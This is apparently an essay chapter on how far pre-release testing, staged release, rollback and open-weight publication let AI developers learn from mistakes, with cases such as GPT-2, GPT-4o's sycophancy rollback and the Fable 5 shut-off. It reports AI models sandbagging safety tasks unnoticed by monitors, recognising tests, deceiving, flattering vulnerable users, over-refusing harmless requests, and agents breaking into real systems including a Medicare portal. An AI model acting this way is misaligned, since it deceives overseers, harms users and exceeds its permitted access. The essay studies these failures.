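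How far testing corroborates the claim that a model is safe depends partly on the number of runs. If a failure has probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one conversation in a million. Testers who try 10,000 conversations have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. If the public then holds 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. If *n* runs produce no failures, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, or 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 runs.

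Testers can do better than random sampling by deliberately searching for failures, as jailbreak testers try to do, but they can only search in the places they think of.

The arithmetic also depends on the model behaving in tests as it will in use. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for humans. A model that can recognise a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

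Developers have tried to deal with this. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra has a section on forecasting misbehaviour by simulating the internal use of Codex, its coding tool, and another on "metagaming", meaning a model's reasoning about how it is being tested or trained. Realistic tests like these should help, but simulating how OpenAI's staff use a coding tool will better predict how the model behaves with programmers than with teenagers or fraudsters.

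A model might also hide what it can do. Two months after GPT-6 Astra's release, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model had underperformed on safety research tasks and that OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed this. If a model did the same in an evaluation of its own abilities, a low score would be very weak evidence that it lacked them.

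Bengio and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice, a problem they call an "evaluation gap". They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

Tests can also suggest more harm than actually occurs. In June 2026 the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Attacks may still rise, as a British official quoted in the article expects.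 An evaluation can establish that a model is able to break into a network, but not whether criminals will use it to do so or whether defenders will have fixed the flaws by then.

### When the test does the damage

Now that models can act on their own on a computer, it is no longer safe to assume that evaluations harm nobody, and the case for treating them as trial runs depends on that assumption. Martin reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in its own cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos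 5.

Afterwards OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve the isolation and monitoring of its systems. OpenAI says it held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted one only on 28 August, under new requirements. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's own staff may use it. This is sensible because a model can cause harm outside the company well before anyone decides to release it.

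However, the more tightly testers isolate a capable model, the less the test resembles the conditions in which people will use it. The institute ran Zero Energy with no internet access, which protected other people's computers, but a real attacker would have that access. Testers can reduce the problem with better simulations, but they can't simulate the whole internet, and connecting the model to the real one makes the trial a small release.

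### Which mistakes show in time

Evaluation is good at finding faults in the model itself that appear often in situations the testers thought to create. The deception in GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been such a fault. Evaluation is also fairly good at finding dangerous abilities, if the testers put in enough effort and treat the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A developer that releases a model with a fault that its tests could easily have revealed can't claim it had no chance to learn.

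Pre-release testing is much weaker at finding rare failures and anything that a model does only when it takes itself to be unobserved. Better methods may narrow both gaps, but some mistakes come from how people use the model rather than from the model itself. Testers can check whether a model gives sound medical advice, but not whether patients who rely on it will have stopped seeing their doctors two years later. Nor can they foresee every purpose that millions of people will find for it. These are the waves of consequences that Rittel and Webber described, and they begin only when people start to use the model.

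## Does releasing a model in stages make each mistake small enough to learn from?

Some mistakes appear only once people use a model, so developers often release it in stages. They let a small group use it first and then widen access in steps, stopping or changing course if something goes wrong. Staged release resembles the piecemeal reform that Popper recommended. It keeps mistakes small if the early users run into the faults that everyone else would have met later, and if the developer is willing to stop when that happens.

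### The ladder of access

A developer can release a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to outsiders it selects, and then to anyone who signs up for the hosted service. Some developers later publish the weights for anyone to download.

Staff use a model for real work, often for much longer than a test lasts. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for long periods. During limited internal use, it took kinds of unwanted actions that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then let some staff use it again. Trial and error worked here much as Popper hoped it would. But employees know that the model is experimental, and very few of them want to use it for fraud.

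Selected outsiders have different problems from the developer's own staff and often run old software that the developer would not think to imitate. They also notice when a safeguard gets in the way of legitimate work. They reveal much less about what criminals will do, because the developer chose them for being trustworthy.

General hosted use opens the model to very large numbers of strangers, some of them malicious. If 1,000 selected users each hold ten conversations a day, together they have about a 12 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million conversations within 13 days, and about a 45 per cent chance within 60 days. Once the public has access, such a failure is likely to appear on the first day. Keeping a stage small limits the harm but makes rare failures harder to find.

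Once a model's weights are public, people can do things that no host would allow, such as removing the safeguards. They can also study the model more closely. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that independent researchers have studied the safety of R1, a nearly frontier model, because the Chinese company DeepSeek published its weights. Outsiders may therefore learn a great deal at this step, but the developer can't monitor how people use the model or take it back.

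Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to learn as much as they can before that point. A developer can let users fine-tune the model through a hosted service without handing over the weights. They argue that a developer running this as a trial will typically not want to restrict what users train on, because it wants to see realistic misuse. A developer can also keep part of the model on its own servers and put the rest on users' machines. This slows the model down, and nobody knows how hard it would be for an attacker to reconstruct the missing part of a large model. Such trials also take time. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it hosted the model for only 12 days before publishing the weights.

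### GPT-2

OpenAI tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued any text it was given. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, but it wrote coherently enough to make OpenAI's staff worry about fake news. For his Oxford doctoral dissertation, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane interviewed people on several sides and reconstructed what happened.

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published the weights of a small version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and kept back three larger ones, the largest with 1.5 billion. In May it explained that it would release the larger versions gradually, so that people could "evaluate the impacts of release after each stage". Each stage made a more powerful version public, whereas companies today usually stage a release by giving more users access to the same model. Nobody could reverse a stage once the weights were public. The harm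 would stay small only because the early versions were weak, and OpenAI could learn about the larger versions only if people's use of the smaller ones was a good guide to them.

OpenAI watched for misuse and gave four outside research groups access to the larger versions. The groups studied how easily disinformation fools people, how extremists might use the model, whether its output was biased, and how to detect text it had generated. The company also wanted to set a precedent. A senior employee told Shevlane that progress was so rapid that unless researchers started changing their publishing habits now, they would not be ready to do so in five years, when it would be very important.

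OpenAI learned only a modest amount in the meantime. In April one of its policy staff warned that the team had far too little research to make good decisions. In November OpenAI published the largest version and reported that the flood of machine-written disinformation had not yet appeared. But the senior member of staff admitted that the spread of similar models had also contributed to the decision to publish.

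Other people had been building those models since the spring. The computing cost $25,000 to $50,000, according to Shevlane, but Google's cloud computing team gave it free to several groups, apparently to advertise its chips. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a similar model specialised in fake news, partly because OpenAI had offered them only restricted access to GPT-2. At first they withheld the largest version from the public, but they sent it to researchers who asked by email, once they had looked up their names online.

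Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and planned to publish it. OpenAI's head of policy explained the possible misuses to him but did not quite persuade him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, told him that GPT-2 itself was probably not very dangerous, but that OpenAI was trying to establish a habit of caution that would matter for later systems. Leahy changed his mind at once and did not release his model, which turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's. In August two graduate students at Brown University published a model about as good as the largest GPT-2, and in September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger one.

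Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. It took about four to seven months before a malicious person could have downloaded a model like the largest GPT-2. Several companies, including Hugging Face and NVIDIA, held back models, some out of respect for OpenAI and some to avoid bad publicity. But OpenAI could delay the spread of the technology only while everyone able to copy it cooperated, and restricting access had given researchers a reason to build their own. A doctoral student at Berkeley described the danger of sharing a model instead. Sharing lets researchers find out together whether people can misuse the model, but if so, "at that point, it's too late".

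An undergraduate could not afford to reproduce a frontier model today, but rival companies can, and some publish their weights. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. If a staged release takes longer than that, a comparable model may be free to download before the release is complete.

No serious harm from GPT-2 came to light during the nine months of its staged release, so nobody found out whether OpenAI would have stopped the release in response to one. By the autumn, OpenAI had little left to withhold.

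### What companies do now

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to companies that maintain critical infrastructure and to other partners in Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company also published a 244-page document on the model, its first such document for a model it was not selling. There Anthropic wrote that it would use the findings to inform the release of later models and their safeguards.

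Anthropic also planned to launch new safeguards with an upcoming Opus model, which did not pose the same level of risk, and to refine them there, according to a passage the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. The company thus meant to learn about dangerous abilities by giving a strong model to trusted users, and about safeguards by releasing a weaker model to everyone. This is a sensible way to divide the problem, but neither trial tests a strong model's safeguards against people who want to get round them.

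Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that its safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biological capabilities. The Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* describes it as the same underlying model with its cyber safeguards lifted, and as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. So between April and June, Anthropic changed the users, the safeguards and the model.

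*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Fable 5 was withdrawn for three weeks from 12 June because Amazon researchers had used it to get information about how to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that other models, including an older one of its own, could have found the same vulnerability. Anthropic may be right about the danger, but Amazon's cloud business had already been a Glasswing partner. That work used a different model, so Amazon's researchers could hardly have discovered a gap in Fable's safeguards through it.

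Anthropic has since made some of the steps permanent. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that security teams and life scientists can apply for abilities that the Fable models block or limit for everyone else. A company that does this has to decide that particular people can be trusted with a dangerous ability, but never that the ability is safe for the general public.

Google took less time. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. It promised a broad release "as soon as possible", once it had gathered feedback and worked on the safeguards (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Thirteen days later, on 10 November, it opened Carbon to businesses, paying developers, and subscribers to a plan that costs at least 100 dollars a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to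 AI Ultra subscribers*). Google had also waited 13 days with its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, from 30 September to 13 October.

The matching intervals may be a coincidence, but they would also fit a timetable that Google fixed in advance. Outsiders could tell which if they knew what the defenders reported and what Google changed as a result. Thirteen days is long enough to learn that a filter blocks legitimate work and adjust it, but much too short to notice a harm that develops slowly. Google also expected to go ahead unless something stopped it, which was the reverse of Stockholm's default.

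Early access is also meant to give defenders time to prepare, whether or not the developer learns anything. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, through which Google chose Carbon's first users, is for governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and others who need to strengthen their defences before new threats arrive. If they can find and repair serious flaws with a fortnight's head start, early access reduces the harm from a mistaken release, though it doesn't make the mistake less likely.

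### Do the lessons carry over to the next model?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, and Anthropic's staged release began with one model and reached the public with another. Releasing models this way assumes that what a developer learns from one model applies to the next. OpenAI has made this assumption the basis of a policy called iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of gradually more capable models and learning from how each is used.

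In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a sudden leap. If it did, the only way to prepare would be to practise by treating weak systems with outsized caution, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. The company now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, the way to make the next system safe is "to learn from the current system", and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Gradual releases also give society time to adapt.

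Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Shevlane's account partly supports him. In 2019 OpenAI released a model, watched what people did with it and then released a larger one, which is very close to what it now calls iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage also thought the post biased the company towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This is a serious worry for any staged release, because the early stages produce small samples and ambiguous incidents, which would seldom give a developer the conclusive evidence it required to stop.

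In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejects the assumption that each mistake will be small enough to learn from. He argues that people will have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if its aims are wrong. He accepts that they can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems first, and he thinks they would work out how to align such a system within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts. In his view, the danger comes mostly from having to succeed on that first try, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

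Yudkowsky then explains why the earlier lessons may not be enough. Developers can correct a model only in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, so the good behaviour they train has to carry over to conditions where they could never practise. A more intelligent system also has options that a weaker one lacked, so new problems may appear, and old ones may return after a first patch has suppressed them. His example of a late problem is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem is typical in how early it appears, about half the problems of a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, will appear only after such deception does.

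Models have already begun to deceive people, while developers could still respond. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after tests that reportedly found more deception. This counts in favour of iterative deployment, because researchers can now study deception in a real model, when they might otherwise have first met it in a far more dangerous one. But it also fits Yudkowsky's argument. If deception appears about halfway through the problems, the other half are still ahead, and developers will have to look for them in models whose good behaviour is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

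Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky says this helps only to the extent that they foresee the problems, manage to reproduce them and find solutions that still work when the real ones arrive, which he thinks sounds "possibly kinda hard". Partial success would still be worth something, since each problem they solve in advance is one fewer to face on the critical try. But if any single remaining problem could be fatal, solving most of them may not help much.

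A supporter of iterative deployment can also reply that if each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, the last safe model should be a good guide to the first dangerous one. Results from the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test are evidence against relying on this. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the test, but GPT-6 Astra, released two months later, solved it in every completed run. So a fairly steady series of models can cross an important threshold in one step. However, the test measured ability, and it doesn't follow that a model's aims would change as abruptly.

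In its 2025 post, OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for future ones, and in its 2026 account of long-running models it accepts that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It concludes that developers need limited deployment, close monitoring and the ability to pause. Yudkowsky objects that developers can pause only if the first serious failure leaves them able to. Years of recoverable failures would not refute him, because he expects those too. His claim is therefore very hard to test in advance, but it could still be true.

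### Is every model a new problem?

Rittel and Webber would have been wary of confident claims on either side of this dispute. Their seventh property of wicked problems is that each one is "essentially unique". They admitted that any two problems have things in common, but argued that however many similarities we list, the new problem might always have another feature that outweighs them all. A city planning a subway may look much like San Francisco and still be wrong to copy San Francisco's solutions, because its residential patterns and commuting habits differ.

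Yudkowsky's argument has the same form, with the new system's ability to kill everyone as the overriding feature. But "might always" is a weak premise by itself, because it is equally true of every new bridge, and engineers still learn a great deal from old ones. The seventh property gives planners a reason to check that an old solution fits before relying on it, but they can't infer from it how often old solutions will fail to fit.

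Uniqueness is partly an argument for staged release, which is one way of making that check. A developer that cannot assume the new model will behave like the old one has more reason to start with a few users. Whether it can learn from an unforeseen difference depends on how much harm is done in finding it. A city that copies the wrong subway gets empty trains and a large debt, and other cities can learn from its mistake. Most faults in hosted models are also small enough to learn from, including the gap that Amazon's researchers found in Fable's safeguards. A fault that could kill everyone is not, and it would be little comfort that lessons usually carry over from one model to the next.

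Yudkowsky's critical try is the first time anyone operates a dangerous enough system, which need not be a release. One of his examples is a system that gains access to the internet without permission. The developer's own staff may well be the ones operating it, at the earliest stage. In that case, choosing carefully which customers to admit first would come too late.

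## What can a company undo when it withdraws a model it hosts?

If a fault gets past both testing and the first users, a developer that hosts the model can withdraw it, which stops the model from doing further harm. The release therefore largely passes the second of the three tests, whether somebody can stop the action, provided the developer is willing to withdraw the model. The third test, whether anyone can repair the effects, is harder to pass, because switching off a model does not by itself undo what it has already done.

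### How a rollback works

Software on the developer's computers passes each user's request to a machine that has a version of the model loaded. If the developer has kept the previous version, it can reload that version and send requests to it instead. Users don't have to install or return anything, so rolling back a model is much easier than recalling a car.

Before a company withdraws a model, someone has to notice the fault, and the company has to decide that it is bad enough to justify the disruption. Afterwards the company should explain what went wrong, because a person who took bad advice from the model can reconsider it only after learning that it was bad.

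Developers also have milder remedies. They can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that they place before every conversation. They can also adjust their classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Both changes are quicker than replacing the model, but they leave the fault in the weights.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had also supported delusions.

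According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began to roll out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its staff watched the early signs over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version was therefore in use for about five days, most of which the company spent noticing the fault and deciding what to do.

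Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the model did well on the company's standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users and later called this the wrong decision.

Users were a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI then tested the model partly by asking whether people liked it. If it had tested with ten times as many users, it would probably have reached the same wrong conclusion with more confidence.

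The rollback restored the older behaviour, and OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let such faults block a launch. But the rollback could not undo what people had already done on the model's encouragement. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which it supplied. That user was testing the model, but someone who was ill could have received the same reply. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, so such a person had no particular reason to suspect that the model had changed. OpenAI's account does not estimate how many people took the model's bad advice.

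### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut-off

OpenAI withdrew its update because it had concluded the update was a mistake. Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 but insisted that releasing them had not been a mistake.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon's researchers soon told the company about the gap they found in Fable's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, and he did so the same day.

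Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Anthropic did not comply. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who used export-control powers to bar it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence.

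Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The ban applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) includes the log of a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute that evening. The last reply came just before 9:58 p.m., and a minute later the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older and less capable Anthropic model. Anthropic had shut down a worldwide service less than five hours after the letter arrived.

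In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. As the company understood it, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. Anthropic argued that if this justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to follow a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

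Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. For one flaw, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tried could do the same, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had seen Amazon's findings, also thought the prompts supported ordinary defensive work. If Anthropic and Moussouris were right, the jailbreak added almost no danger, and withdrawing the model was a mistake.

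The government still had some reason to worry. Anthropic had said for months that models of this class were too dangerous for the public without strong safeguards, and outsiders had found a gap in those safeguards within days. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Peter Girnus, a security researcher who thought that a company that kept describing its product as a munition should have expected a government to believe it. Anthropic also thought that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A general worry about future jailbreaks is a reason for closer testing, but it hardly explains a 90-minute deadline.

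Anthropic could withdraw the model but did not want to. The government wanted it withdrawn, but used a legal tool meant for exports, and experts quoted by Dawn doubted that this tool covered software people use remotely. The order restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it shut the model down for Americans too.

### What came back, and what the shut-off cost

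On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shut-off.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the government early access to future models with significant new abilities relevant to national security, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

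The model customers got back differed somewhat from the one they had lost. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests, which then went to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints that Fable also refused basic biology questions.

The shut-off itself probably did most customers little harm. *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, by the technology advisory firm Gartner, points out that Fable had been available for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. Gartner told customers to decide which tasks could move to another model and which they should pause, and warned that people might have to take back some work that no weaker model could do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that businesses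 using such models might also need a way to check their users' nationality.

Security teams had more to lose, because Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos 5 to defend their systems. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Experts quoted by Scientific American argued that the order could slow down the people who find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them, and that leaving allies' infrastructure exposed could also hurt the United States. These were forecasts, and 19 days is a short time to test them. Still, when a model is dangerous, it is easy to overlook that withdrawing it also takes it away from the people using it for protection.

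### What withdrawal leaves in place

An agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can change or copy things its developer does not control. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that it had accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the files were not believed to include personal information at that stage, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

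Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) explains that the agent found a way to make the server run its instructions without a private account or password, and that it reached four government systems. OpenAI found out in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, so the agent was apparently not part of a public release and there was no product to withdraw. But a customer's agent could do the same, and switching off the model would not undo anything the agent had done on another organisation's server.

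Only the organisation that owns the server can repair it, and it must first know about the break-in. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in, in an email to a public inbox. Officials read it the next day, informed the country's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also reports delays in Canberra. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. When a company rolls back a model, the explanation comes last and can look like a courtesy to users, but Australian officials needed OpenAI's explanation before they could start checking for damage.

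Some of a withdrawn model's abilities can also remain in other models. A developer can copy them without having the model's weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500, then used the examples to train a small model called Alpaca. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but the examples remained public, and anyone could still train models on them. Distillation can pass on faults as well as skills, and correcting the original model does not remove those faults from models already trained on its outputs.

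The Stanford researchers built Alpaca on Meta's LLaMA. Meta had offered LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied, in February 2023, but about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. A company whose hosted model was stolen would be in a similar position. Withdrawing the model would cut off its customers, but the thief could go on using the copy, just as if the company had published the weights. The thief might not get the classifiers, which are separate systems that run alongside the model. Someone who stole only Fable's weights would therefore have the model without one of its main safeguards.

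Finally, people can come to depend on a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some as though they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. There had been no comparable protest four months earlier, when OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had been in use for less than a week. By August, people had been talking to GPT-4o for 15 months. Gartner made a similar point about Fable, whose customers had had only three days to build their work around it.

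### Does every reversal create new problems?

Rittel and Webber's heading, which says that every solution is a one-shot operation, is wrong about hosted models. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update, saw that it was a mistake and restored the old version within a week. Rittel and Webber's narrower claim, that every trial counts when it is effectively irreversible and its consequences last, holds up much better. It applies to a copied government file, stolen model weights or a patient who followed dangerous advice, but not to excessive praise from GPT-4o for someone's poem. Most uses of a faulty model cause no harm that needs repair, but a company with hundreds of millions of users may be responsible for a few that do.

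Rittel and Webber also warned that every attempt to undo a decision poses another set of wicked problems. The Fable shut-off fits that description, because Anthropic and the government then had to ask how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is withdrawn, and there was no agreed answer. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Such a scale should make disputes more precise, but somebody would still have to decide what score justifies cutting off hundreds of millions of users. Rittel and Webber thought no formula could settle that sort of value judgment.

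The consequences also spread beyond Anthropic. The government asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fortune (2026) reported a view that OpenAI might now hesitate before releasing a model, for fear that a similar order would cost it billions in revenue, and that foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. Anthropic told prospective investors that such orders could happen again and could damage its reputation whatever the outcome (Business Standard, 2026, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*).

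But most of these problems came from the way the government intervened. If Anthropic had agreed to move everyone to Opus 4.8 for a few days while it improved a classifier, customers would have been annoyed, but foreign governments would have had much less reason to worry about depending on American models. OpenAI's rollback raised the question of how agreeable a model should be, which also has no final answer, but OpenAI already faced that question before the rollback. Rittel and Webber were right that undoing a decision is a new decision with its own consequences, but they exaggerated in suggesting that those consequences are always as troublesome as the original ones.

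Withdrawing a model tends to get harder with time. Three days after Fable's launch, its customers could easily go back to an older model, but the government was acting on a single disputed report. After 15 months, OpenAI knew far more about GPT-4o, but its users resisted losing it. A developer can keep withdrawal easier for longer by running the old version alongside the new one for the first few months, because customers then have less reason to rebuild their work around the new model before anyone knows whether it will stay available.

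## What can still be undone once the weights are public?

OpenAI could roll back its GPT-4o update because the model ran on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people run the model on theirs. The developer can delete its own copy and publish a better version, but it can't make anyone else delete the old one or switch to the new one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that a company can open a closed model whenever it likes, but that nobody can reverse the decision afterward. Three of the eight contributors work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own frontier models, so the warning does not come only from opponents of open release.

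### What the developer gives up

A developer can publish its filters with the weights, but as Casper and colleagues note, anyone who has the model can run it without them. Published filters still help honest businesses avoid accidents.

A model's trained refusals are part of the weights, so users can't leave them out in the same way, but they can remove them by fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues report that even fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may damage the safeguards without noticing.

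Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need the skill to remove them, because one competent team can do it and post the result for everyone else to download. The safeguards therefore have to withstand the most capable person who wants to remove them, not just the average user.

The developer also loses sight of what people do with the model. A company that hosts a model may notice that a customer is trying to hack into a bank, and can close the account. If the customer runs a downloaded copy instead, no requests reach the developer. Researchers can track the altered versions that people post on public sites, but not the copies people keep to themselves. OpenAI took about three days to recognise that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, even though all the traffic passed through its own machines. The developer of an open model might learn of a more serious fault through news reports,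 because it can't observe how people use their copies.

Finally, a fix reaches only the people who install it. Ordinary software has the same problem, but most of its customers want security fixes and are just slow to install them, while someone misusing a model prefers the version with the fault.

### How far copies spread

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, at more than 3 million a month from the website Hugging Face alone. Automated systems often download the same file repeatedly, so fewer people than that are downloading it. But if only one download in a thousand left a lasting copy somewhere new, that would still add 3,000 copies a month.

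Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. They also report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

A publisher can do little to recall a model once people have downloaded it. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team published a model called WizardLM-2 and took it down about a day later because the team had forgotten to run a test for toxic output that the company required. People who had already downloaded the model put copies back online. There is no sign that this did serious harm, but the team could not have recalled the model even if the missed test had revealed a serious danger.

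Taking a model down still has some effect, because many people who would have clicked on an official link won't go looking for a copy. Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when companies stop offering it as a service. The largest models need expensive machines and skilled staff, so most people can use them only if a company runs them. By dropping such a model, a few hosting companies can greatly reduce the number of people with access to it, but they can't stop a well-funded criminal group or a foreign government from using it.

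### Getting a model out of American companies

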